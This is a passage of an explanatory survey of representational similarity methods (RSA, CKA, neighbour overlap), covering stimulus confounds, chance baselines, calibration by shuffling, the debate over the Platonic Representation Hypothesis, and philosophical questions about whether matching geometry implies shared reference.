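In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to each person's similarity judgements separately. Eight people each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started from DreamSim, a model of average human similarity judgements, and learned a separate set of 1,792 feature weights for each person, with a penalty for moving the weights away from 1. They then used either the personal or the general version to retrain models that predict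 each person's brain responses. The models retrained with the personal versions matched people's judgements best overall. Unlike those retrained with the general version, they also reproduced the pattern of which participants judged alike. This suggests that the weights captured real differences between people, although the study had only eight participants.

These results support small adjustments for individuals better than they support the full maps researchers fit to THINGS. A full map can have more than a million adjustable numbers. The THINGS choices also come from thousands of people, so many individual differences average out. Avitan and Golan suggest using the variation between people to constrain the map. For example, researchers could measure how much reweighting it takes to turn one person's similarities into another's, and allow a model no more than that.

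## How the choice of stimuli changes the result

Changing the stimuli, like fitting a map, can raise a model's score without changing the model. For the robin, penguin, bat and plane, the correlation between the human distances and the flight model's distances was 0.37. Without the penguin, only three pairs remain, and people and the model put them in the same order, with robin–bat closest and robin–plane furthest apart, so the correlation rises to 1.00. Removing any other picture instead gives 0.50.

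Three pairs are weak evidence, because two unrelated systems would rank them in the same order one time in six. More pictures of the same kinds would reduce the role of chance, but this model could still show excellent agreement with people on a thousand photographs of songbirds, bats and planes, because they include nothing like the penguin.

### Mimic and modulation effects

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways stimuli can mislead researchers. In the mimic effect, two systems that respond to different properties have similar geometries because those properties are correlated in the stimuli. In the modulation effect, the similarity score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli researchers sample.

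Both effects appear in the photographs from the earlier probe example, in which 95% of the birds and 5% of the other things can fly. Suppose one system represents only whether a photograph shows a bird, and another represents only whether the thing in it can fly. Each system assigns two photographs a distance of 1 if they differ in its property and 0 if they don't. If birds make up half the photographs, things that can fly also make up half, and the correlation between the two systems' distances is the square of the correlation between the two properties.

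| Photographs | Birds that fly | Other things that fly | Correlation between properties | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Balanced collection | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions only | 0% | 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the probe that detected only flight would get every answer wrong on these photographs, but RSA gives a perfect score. This is because both systems sort the photographs into the same two groups, and RSA compares only distances, which don't depend on which group is which.

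The usual checks don't detect a confound. Shuffling the labels destroys the structure it creates along with all other structure, so a correlation of 0.81 on the original collection would be highly significant. A model that relies on the confound can also reach the noise ceiling.

Dujmović and colleagues demonstrate both effects with two systems defined by formulas. Each stimulus is a point with two coordinates. The first system uses an RBF kernel,

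e^(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²),

where σ is the bandwidth, so only the distance between x and y counts. The second system uses the cosine of the angle between x and y, so only their directions count.

The researchers drew 50 points around each of two centres. In one set, which stood for birds and bicycles, the centres were (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 apart and lie in very different directions (cosine 0.25). Both systems separated the two clusters, and their similarity matrices were highly correlated. In the other set, which stood for dogs and planes, the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction (cosine 1). The first system still separated the clusters, but the second could not separate them by direction, and the correlation was low even though the formulas had not changed.

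### Networks that rely on a single pixel

In the next experiments, Dujmović and colleagues used real photographs. They added one coloured pixel to each photograph in CIFAR-10, in a position that depended on its class. A network trained on the original photographs ignored the pixel. Three others trained on altered photographs relied on it completely. These three classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than guessing on the originals.

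The three networks differed in where the pixels were. For one of them, the researchers arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between the ten classes. For example, if the ordinary network placed cats near dogs and far from ships, the pixel for cats was near the pixel for dogs and far from the one for ships. On altered photographs, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network came close to the noise ceiling, which is about the score two ordinary networks would get with each other. The other two networks scored much lower. On the original photographs, all three scored low.

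The choice of test pictures probably improved the result, because the researchers used only the five photographs per class whose activations were closest to the class average. This left out much of the variation within classes.

They then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys viewing 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The confound was a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, whose position depended on the category, so that the distances between patches followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the original pictures did. Decision variable correlation, described earlier, should separate the two networks, because the patch is identical in every picture of a category and so can't predict which of those pictures a monkey's brain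 represents most clearly.

In these experiments, the researchers used the target system's own distances to place the confound. A confound in real photographs would match a brain's distances this closely only by coincidence, so the last experiment used a more realistic arrangement. Its pictures showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy, without consulting the brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched fMRI recordings from people as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. Networks with randomly placed pixels matched significantly less well.

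Many real properties follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a plane. A system that uses only texture could therefore have much the same geometry as one that uses only shape.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism is "not just possible but also probable". Their evidence that it is probable is weaker. The monkeys and people had seen the pictures without the added pixels, and the patch networks scored low when they processed the same unaltered pictures as the monkeys. A texture confound would be harder to catch this way, because texture is already in the pictures that both systems see. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether such confounds explain any published match. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses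 Can Be Problematic* (2024), a workshop paper by the same group, argues that such confounds probably exist in current datasets. It points out that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision, a mismatch that confounds would explain.

The modulation effect has more direct support from a 2021 study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, cited by Dujmović and colleagues. The study found that the match between networks and the human brain depended on the set of images.

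*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), which appeared a few months before the critique, still gives a reason to measure geometry. It explains that a linear decoder uses a single direction in the activations, while the full distance matrix captures the information available along any direction, provided that the noise is equal in all of them. Two systems with the same matrix therefore support the same linear distinctions among the stimuli in the experiment. This is compatible with the critique. In the original collection above, the bird system and the flight system do draw nearly the same distinction, but the matrix can't show which property produced it or what either system would do with more penguins.

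### Similar inputs as a common cause

Two networks can also look alike because neither has changed its input much. Even a layer with random weights produces similar activations for photographs with similar pixels. Two such layers given the same photographs both preserve some of the similarities among the pixels, so their geometries are similar even though neither layer has learned anything.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers made two "random" networks by adding different noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of the original classifier and a version trained further on similar photographs had a CKA of 0.95, although they should have had more in common.

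Their correction subtracts the part of each network's similarity matrix that the input can explain. If K is the network's matrix and K₀ holds the similarities among the raw inputs, the corrected matrix is

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩.

This value of α makes the remainder as small as possible. Researchers correct both networks' matrices and then compute CKA or RSA as before. CKA requires an extra step to remove the negative components that subtraction can create. In the example with 20 photographs, the correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which put them in the expected order.

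The four pictures in the CKA example show why the correction works and where it can fail. Suppose the robin and the plane have sky behind them, the penguin and the lorry do not, and the similarity of the raw photographs depends only on this difference. Two networks both carry the sky signal with a strength of 3. The first also responds to animals with a strength of 1, and the second also responds to red things (the robin and the lorry) with a strength of 1. Their CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. Subtracting the input similarity removes the sky signal, and the corrected CKA is 0. This is the right answer if the networks only passed on the colour of the background.

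If both networks had instead learned to recognise flight from the shape of wings, every number would stay the same, because the things that fly in these four pictures are the ones with sky behind them. The correction would then remove a concept that the networks really share. The same can happen in comparisons with people. Birds look alike partly because they are birds, so subtracting visual similarity also subtracts some of the evidence for a shared concept of a bird. A corrected score of zero therefore shows only that the match can't be separated from similarities in the input.

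The correction can also remove too little, because it accounts only for the kind of similarity that K₀ measures. A single added pixel hardly changes the overall similarity of two photographs, so the correction would have left the pixel networks' scores almost unchanged. The correction also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, which Cui and colleagues found adequate, especially in early layers.

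Cui and colleagues also tested whether the measures could distinguish related networks from random ones. They compared an ImageNet classifier with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then counted how many of these pairs scored above the range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks either by adding strong noise to the weights or by shuffling the weights. The table gives averages over eight successive blocks of layers.

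| Measure | Pairs detected, noisy weights | Pairs detected, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 24% | 41% |
| Corrected CKA | 50% | 51% |
| RSA | 2% | 15% |
| Corrected RSA | 25% | 26% |

The improvement came from the earlier blocks. In the fourth block, corrected CKA detected every pair, while ordinary CKA detected none against noisy weights and 28% against shuffled ones. In the last four blocks, hardly any measure detected anything. The two kinds of network had learned different classes and may really differ in their later layers, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the measures.

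A common input causes a related problem for regression. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two types of retinal cell. When a small light flashes at the centre of the area that both cells cover, one cell fires more and the other fires less. A regression from the stimulus can predict both cells well, although their responses are opposite. RSA would not distinguish them either if one response rose exactly as much as the other fell, because the distances between stimuli would be identical. Toneva and colleagues propose fitting a regression to one brain region and correlating its predictions with the activity of another, which would give a negative correlation for these two cells.

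### Stimuli that separate explanations

Researchers can deal with a suspected confound when they choose the stimuli. The simplest way is to cross the two properties, as in the balanced collection above, which has 25 photographs each of flying birds, flightless birds, other things that fly and other things that don't. The distances a bird system would produce then have a correlation of −0.01 with those a flight system would produce, so a model's or a person's distances can match one set without matching the other. All four combinations are necessary, since the exceptions alone gave a correlation of 1.00.

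This is close to how Dujmović and colleagues would like researchers to use RSA. They accept comparing brain data with a matrix built from a specific hypothesis, for example that brightness explains the differences between pictures. They object to comparing two complex systems on uncontrolled photographs, where many hypotheses predict the same matrix.

Some existing datasets already vary useful properties independently. The monkey recordings, for example, used pictures of objects in random poses on random backgrounds, so researchers can separate the object's contribution from the background's. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) uses these recordings to examine which visual features allow networks to predict brain activity, and concludes that accurate prediction is not a good measure of whether a network and the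 brain are alike.

Crossing works only for properties that researchers have thought of, and it soon becomes impractical. Each additional property with two values doubles the number of combinations, so ten such properties produce 1,024 combinations. Some combinations may not exist, and others may be so strange that people judge them differently.

Controversial stimuli avoid the need to list the properties. Researchers start with two or more candidate models and look for stimuli on which the models disagree. Suppose that an anchored question asks whether a bat is more like a robin or a mouse. If one model gives "robin" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.7, a person's answer says little about which model is better. If the second model gives it 0.2, either answer is four times as probable under one model as under the other. When the first model is right, one answer to the second kind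 of question provides, on average, as much evidence as about 32 answers to the first. (The measure of evidence here is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.)

In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte generated controversial images for networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then asked people what the images showed. The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned what images are like in general, not only how to tell the classes apart. No network fully explained the answers. Controversial images could also help with the failures of model recovery that Avitan and Golan found. However, they distinguish only between the models that researchers include, and two models can agree on an image for the same wrong reason.

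Model metamers test a single network. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another stimulus but produces almost the same activations at some layer. The adjusted images that Athanasiadis and colleagues used to train their stitching maps are an example. If the network ignores the same differences as people, a metamer of a robin should still look like a robin to a person. Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 with networks for vision and hearing, and people often could not recognise metamers made from the later layers.

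Adding a metamer to the stimuli can sharply lower a perfect score. The flight model and people agreed completely on the robin, the bat and the plane. A metamer of the robin that looks like noise to people is at distance 0 from the robin in the model, and has the robin's distances to the bat and the plane. If people place it at distance 10 from all three, the rank correlation falls from 1.00 to −0.09. This reveals a real difference between the model and people, but how much it matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model that fails only on synthetic noise may still apply "bird" as people do to everything they are likely to show it.

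### From concrete objects to abstract concepts

Most of the evidence so far concerns things that people can photograph, like lions and banjos. The concepts that matter most for AI safety, such as honesty and harm, are abstract, and the results may not carry over to them.

In their study of 77 language models, Studdiford and colleagues checked their results for objects by repeating the analysis with 213 words for emotions, including "love" and "alienation". Much the same model characteristics predicted a close match with people. The closeness of the match correlated with the width of a model's layers at 0.54 for objects and 0.56 for emotions, and with maximum context length at 0.35 for objects and 0.31 for emotions. After controlling for the other characteristics, instruction tuning predicted an R² about 0.14 higher for objects and 0.24 higher for emotions.

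This shows that the ranking of models depends on similar things in both cases, but the models could still match people better in one case than in the other. The result may also not be specific to emotions. As argued earlier, instruction tuning could raise scores by making models answer the question properly, which would help with any set of words.

Within the set of 128 objects, models matched people better on concepts that people rate as more concrete or more typical of their category, and better within categories such as furniture and containers than within animals and food. If the effect of concreteness continues beyond objects, the match should be worse for abstract words. But all 128 concepts were concrete, so this would be a long extrapolation. Abstract concepts also don't always vary more between people. In the comparison of 41 languages mentioned at the start, kinship and number words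 matched better across languages than words for natural kinds.

Abstract concepts also need different stimuli. The answer to most random triplets of objects depends on category, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model has the concept "dangerous". A cobra, a robin and a chainsaw would be more informative. Someone who groups by category picks the chainsaw as the odd one out, and someone who groups by danger picks the robin. Both answers are reasonable, so researchers would need to tell people and models which property to consider.

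Honesty is harder to isolate. An honest statement expresses what the speaker believes, but in ordinary text such statements also tend to be true and may be phrased more confidently. Separating honesty, truth and confidence takes eight kinds of statement, one for each combination, including a sincere but hesitant mistake and a confident lie that happens to be true.

Relational concepts can't be tested with single items. "The cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" contain the same animals and action, so a system that only combines word meanings would represent them identically. A test of the concept "chases" has to include such reversed pairs and check whether the model groups each sentence with others in which the same animal does the chasing, even when the wording differs.

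## High scores produced by chance, model width and search over layers

Even without a confound in the stimuli, some measures give high scores to unrelated representations. The score expected by chance, called the null baseline, depends on the measure, the number of stimuli and the size of the networks. A CKA of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence of similarity in one comparison and no evidence in another.

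### What two random matrices score

Suppose we fill two matrices with independent random numbers that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each matrix has n rows for the stimuli and d columns for the units. Nothing connects the two, but their linear CKA is about

d/(n + d).

This follows from the version of CKA that compares units, ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n random products, and its square averages n, so the numerator is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, so their squares add up to about dn². The roughly d² other entries have squares that average n, which adds about d²n. ‖XᵀX‖² is therefore about nd(n + d), and so is ‖YᵀY‖², which makes the denominator about nd(n + d) as well. CKA is then about nd²/(nd(n + d)), or d/(n + d).

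With 1,000 units and 1,000 stimuli, the chance level is 0.5. With 4,096 units and the 1,854 objects in THINGS, it is 0.69, and it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. This happens because a random vector's inner product with itself is about d, the number of units, while its inner product with another random vector is typically only about √d. In a wide layer, the diagonal therefore dominates both matrices of inner products between stimuli, and the two diagonals always match.

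Wider layers can inflate CKA even when the two networks' representations are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, proves that if two representations share part of their signal and the number of stimuli stays fixed, their CKA rises towards 1 as the layers widen. This happens even if their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited stimuli.

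Real activations are less random than this, because many units vary together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all possible ways of pairing the stimuli as

√(D₁D₂)/(n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two representations, calculated as in the study by Avitan and Golan. If two layers of 4,096 units each have an effective dimensionality of only 20, their chance level with 1,854 stimuli is about 0.01. The number of units alone is therefore a poor guide to the baseline. For the two networks in the four-picture example, the formula gives 0.41. Their actual score of 0.22 is lower than the average score from pairing the pictures at random.

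Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much simpler baseline. If two systems are unrelated and there are n stimuli, each of a stimulus's k nearest neighbours in one system has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, the expected overlap is about 0.01, however wide the layers are. RSA's chance level is close to zero because a correlation subtracts the average distance from each matrix.

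### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA sets the diagonal entries to zero and adjusts the centering to compensate. Unrelated representations then score zero on average. In the four-picture example, debiased CKA is −0.32, the same as RSA on squared distances, which also leaves out the diagonal. Its average over all 24 ways of pairing the pictures is exactly zero.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

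They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from the THINGS project. The fMRI data covered 720 images. Primary visual cortex had 997 measured volumes of tissue on average, and a face-responsive region in the left hemisphere had 112. For n images and representations of widths d₁ and d₂, the chance level for random numbers is √(d₁d₂/((n + d₁)(n + d₂))). Against a layer of 512 units, noise would score about 0.49 for visual cortex and 0.24 for the face region, a difference that a researcher could easily mistake for a finding about the brain.

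As a control, Murphy and colleagues shuffled the brain responses so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography, so most of the score had nothing to do with what the participants were looking at. Debiased CKA fell to zero with shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was small but positive for several fMRI regions, and it matched early visual areas with early layers and later areas with later ones. Sexton and Love did not find this traditional pattern when they inserted brain activity into a network. For magnetoencephalography, debiased CKA showed no match, although Murphy and colleagues think that cleaner recordings might reveal one.

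### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many scores is partly due to chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare.

Suppose pairs of unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two models with two layers each have four pairs of layers to compare, and the best of four independent scores averages 0.12. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the best score averages about 0.15. For models with 24 and 40 layers, the best of the 960 scores averages about 0.16. The best score rises slowly as the number of pairs grows, and even more slowly in real networks, because neighbouring layers are similar and their scores aren't independent. But deeper models are usually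 wider too, so width and the search over layers both make larger models look more alike.

Picking the highest score across layers inflates the result even when each score is debiased, because the highest of many scores that average zero is above zero. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest CKA rose with depth. It still rose when they corrected the score for each pair of layers before taking the maximum, so they correct the maximum itself.

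### Calibration by shuffling

Their method uses the data to estimate the chance level, so it works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the stimuli in one model, using the same order for all of its layers, so that the robin in one model is now paired with, say, the lorry in the other.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
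4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort these shuffled maximums together with T, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold c. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

The last step rescales the scores so that the chance threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1. For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26. The evidence of similarity is therefore stronger for the pair of models with the lower original score.

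The method resembles the shuffling test for RSA, but that test only produces a p-value. With many stimuli, even a tiny similarity is statistically significant, so a p-value can't show whether similarity grows with model size.

Shuffling tests whether the correct pairing matters, but not why. Calibration therefore misses confounds, as the shuffling test for RSA does, and the networks that relied on a single coloured pixel would pass. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero when Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, but those inputs had no structure for the networks to preserve. Photographs have such structure, and the correction by Cui and colleagues addresses this problem.

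The method also assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable. If a collection contains ten photographs of each animal, shuffling all of them independently breaks up groups that belong together. Researchers can shuffle whole groups instead, or shuffle only within groups to test whether two systems agree on finer distinctions. Shuffling the bird photographs among themselves barely changes the score if the systems agree only on which photographs show birds, but lowers it if they also agree that a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a penguin.

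### Are models converging on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim affected by these problems. It argues that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. An image and its caption are two partial records of the same scene, so a system that models the scene well should learn similar relations from either one.

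Part of their evidence is a survey of earlier findings that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. The rest comes from comparing vision models, which processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the captions. The researchers measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Scores were higher for language models that predicted text better.

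Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The widest representation had eight times as many dimensions as there were stimuli. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
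| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel fell to about zero after calibration, so models also didn't agree on how close the neighbours were. Videos and their descriptions gave similar results.

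All 204 pairs in the reanalysis had a significant match on both kinds of measure, so it does not show that the models' overall geometries are unrelated. The increase with ability largely disappeared, though some of it remained for linear CKA. The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because its chance level is already zero, and according to a formula from Shi and colleagues, shuffling 1,024 stimuli typically moves it by only about 0.001. Calibration should therefore hardly change its trend, and in four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested, it changed by at most 0.06.

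### Which neighbours, and how far away

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the two measures compared in the reanalysis differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the results differed.

To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the stimuli with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap increased with model size much as neighbour overlap did.

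They then also required the shared links to match in length. A link whose scaled lengths are a in one model and b in the other counts for exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ). The smaller τ is, the closer the lengths have to be. The last two columns show how much of the original calibrated agreement remained.

| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Neighbour agreement remaining | Tree agreement remaining |
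|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because smaller weights lower any score. The more informative result is that the increase with model size also weakened as the required precision rose, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, much more than on distances. But a τ of 0.01 is a very strict standard. Two copies of one model trained from different random starts may not meet it either, so they would be a useful comparison.

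The evidence for global agreement is also weaker than it looks. The tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats a local one. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

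### A partial defence of global convergence

Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) goes further in defending the original claim, arguing that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA.

The threshold for the highest score tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which need not be the layer with the best match. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10, giving a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best layer scores 0.40, but the high effective dimensionality of another layer raises the threshold to 0.35. The larger model's calibrated score is 0.08, even though its best match may be better than the small model's.

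Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead compared layers at a fixed position, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

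This is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't establish convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The researchers had also predicted that calibrating each pair of LLaMA-1 layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. Data preparation also mattered. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations and scaled every vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors, the trends halfway through the BLOOMZ models changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the agreement on neighbours that survived calibration may not always increase with model size.

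That agreement is also small. With 256 images, vision and language models typically shared about 9% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 4% by chance. With 16,384 images, they shared less than 1%, though this was still about 14 times the chance level. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) had reported a similar drop on much larger collections and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test becoming harder. Among 256 images, a robin's ten nearest neighbours might include any bird, but among 16,384 they might all be small brown birds on branches. Overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models agree much less on fine distinctions than on broad ones.

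### Comparing models with people

Models could converge with one another without converging on human concepts, so researchers have to test the match with people directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the hypothesis predicts a growing match with brains only if brains share the representation that models are approaching. Models could also become alike because they learn from similar data with similar objectives. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, more accurate image classifiers matched monkeys' brains less well, so better performance doesn't guarantee a closer match with biological vision.

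The null baseline matters more in comparisons with human data, which usually cover few stimuli. Suppose a map of human judgements has 66 dimensions and a model's layer has 1,024, all independent and with equal variance. Their CKA would be about 0.11 by chance with 1,854 objects, but about 0.55 with only 128. Chance scores would be lower in real data, which have lower effective dimensionality, but scores from studies with different numbers of stimuli still can't be compared without correction.

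Bavaresco and colleagues also searched over layers, and scores from such a search need correcting whatever the measure. Researchers can repeat the same search on shuffled data, or choose the layer using half of the stimuli and score it on the other half.

When one of the systems is a person, the noise ceiling should also replace 1 in the last step of the calibration. Suppose a model's best layer scores 0.45, the threshold from shuffling is 0.10 and the noise ceiling is 0.60. With 1 as the maximum, the calibrated score is 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. With the noise ceiling as the maximum, it is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, which means the model's score is 70% of the way from chance to the best possible score.

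## Whether matching geometry means referring to the same things

Similarity scores don't measure reference, which is the relation between a concept and the things in the world it is about. A model whose scores reach the noise ceiling could still have a representation of "bird" that isn't about birds. RSA grew partly out of an argument philosophers were already having long before, about whether structure could substitute for reference.

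### Meaning as position in a space

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents a thing as a pattern of activity across its neurons. Such a pattern is a position in a space with one dimension per neuron, and nearby positions would have similar meanings. In a later example, faces occupy a space whose dimensions correspond to visible properties such as nose width, so faces that look alike lie close together. On this view, two people can understand each other if their concepts are similar, even if they are never identical.

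Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions in a space have no meaning until someone specifies what the dimensions stand for. In a space of faces, if the nose dimension recorded the weight of the face's owner instead, neighbouring faces would no longer look alike. Their *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) gives the example of two people who both think about Nebraska, only one of whom has heard of Guadalajara and has a view about how far away it is. Her space has a dimension that his lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. Fodor and Lepore called this the collateral information problem, as *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* explains.

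Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare spaces that don't share dimensions. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. They encoded the samples in four ways, using 1 to 96 input units, and gave the networks one to ten hidden units. For each network, they ranked the distances between all pairs of samples in the hidden layer, then compared the rankings across networks. Networks with at least three hidden units produced similar rankings, whatever their encoding. The encodings themselves did not match well, so this similarity did not simply come from the inputs. However, the networks had all learned the same five labels, which would make some agreement likely.

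Churchland called this a decisive answer in 1998, two years before Laakso and Cottrell published it. Fodor and Lepore replied that it explains how two systems with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but not what those states are about. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, which reports the pixel experiments described earlier, illustrates their point with two people's concepts of a dog. One person rates dogs "small" on a scale for size and "medium" on one for speed. The other rates them "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness. The positions are the same, but the two people think of dogs quite differently.

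Laakso and Cottrell answered part of the objection, because their method doesn't assume that each neuron stands for one property. But it is still an open question what the whole arrangement is about.

### What structure leaves undetermined

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the physical world outside our perceptions, but not the nature of the things and relations that have that structure. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing beyond the number of things. For example, anyone can list a key, a lamp, a shoe and a spoon in some order, and the relation "comes earlier in the list" then has the same structure as "is colder than" among four cups of water at different temperatures. If any relation is allowed, any four things have that structure.

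RSA avoids this triviality because researchers choose the relation in advance, namely distance between activations, and the score can turn out low. Newman's objection applies to the next step, which is inferring what a structure represents from the fact that it matches. One reply is to allow only natural relations, such as "is colder than", and exclude arbitrary ones, such as the order of a list. But that adds a condition about the world, so structure alone no longer determines what is represented.

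If a structure is symmetrical, its distances do not even determine which item is which. Suppose a person represents "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" at the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Reversing the order puts "cold" at 4 and "hot" at 1, but neighbouring words are still 1 apart and the two extremes are still 3 apart. Someone who had only the table of distances could not tell the hot end from the cold end. If a model has four positions with the same spacing, two of the 24 ways to pair them with the person's positions preserve every distance.

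RSA avoids the difficulty only because researchers supply the pairing. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) removed the need to match units, but researchers still have to match stimuli. They know which row of each matrix belongs to "hot" because they presented the word. Even then, the score doesn't show that the two systems mean the same thing by "hot". If a model applied "hot" to cold things, "warm" to cool things and so on, its RSA score with a person would still be 1.00.

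Uneven spacing removes the symmetry. If "boiling" is at position 7, reversing the order puts the widest gap at the wrong end, and only one pairing preserves all the distances. But five words for prices with the same spacing would fit just as well. We can tell from the distances which word is the extreme one, but not whether the words concern heat or money.

### Recovering the pairing from geometry

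Real concepts are much less regular than four evenly spaced words, so the distances alone may be enough to work out the pairing. Researchers call this unsupervised alignment. It is a stricter test than RSA because the method must infer which representation in one system corresponds to "robin" in the other.

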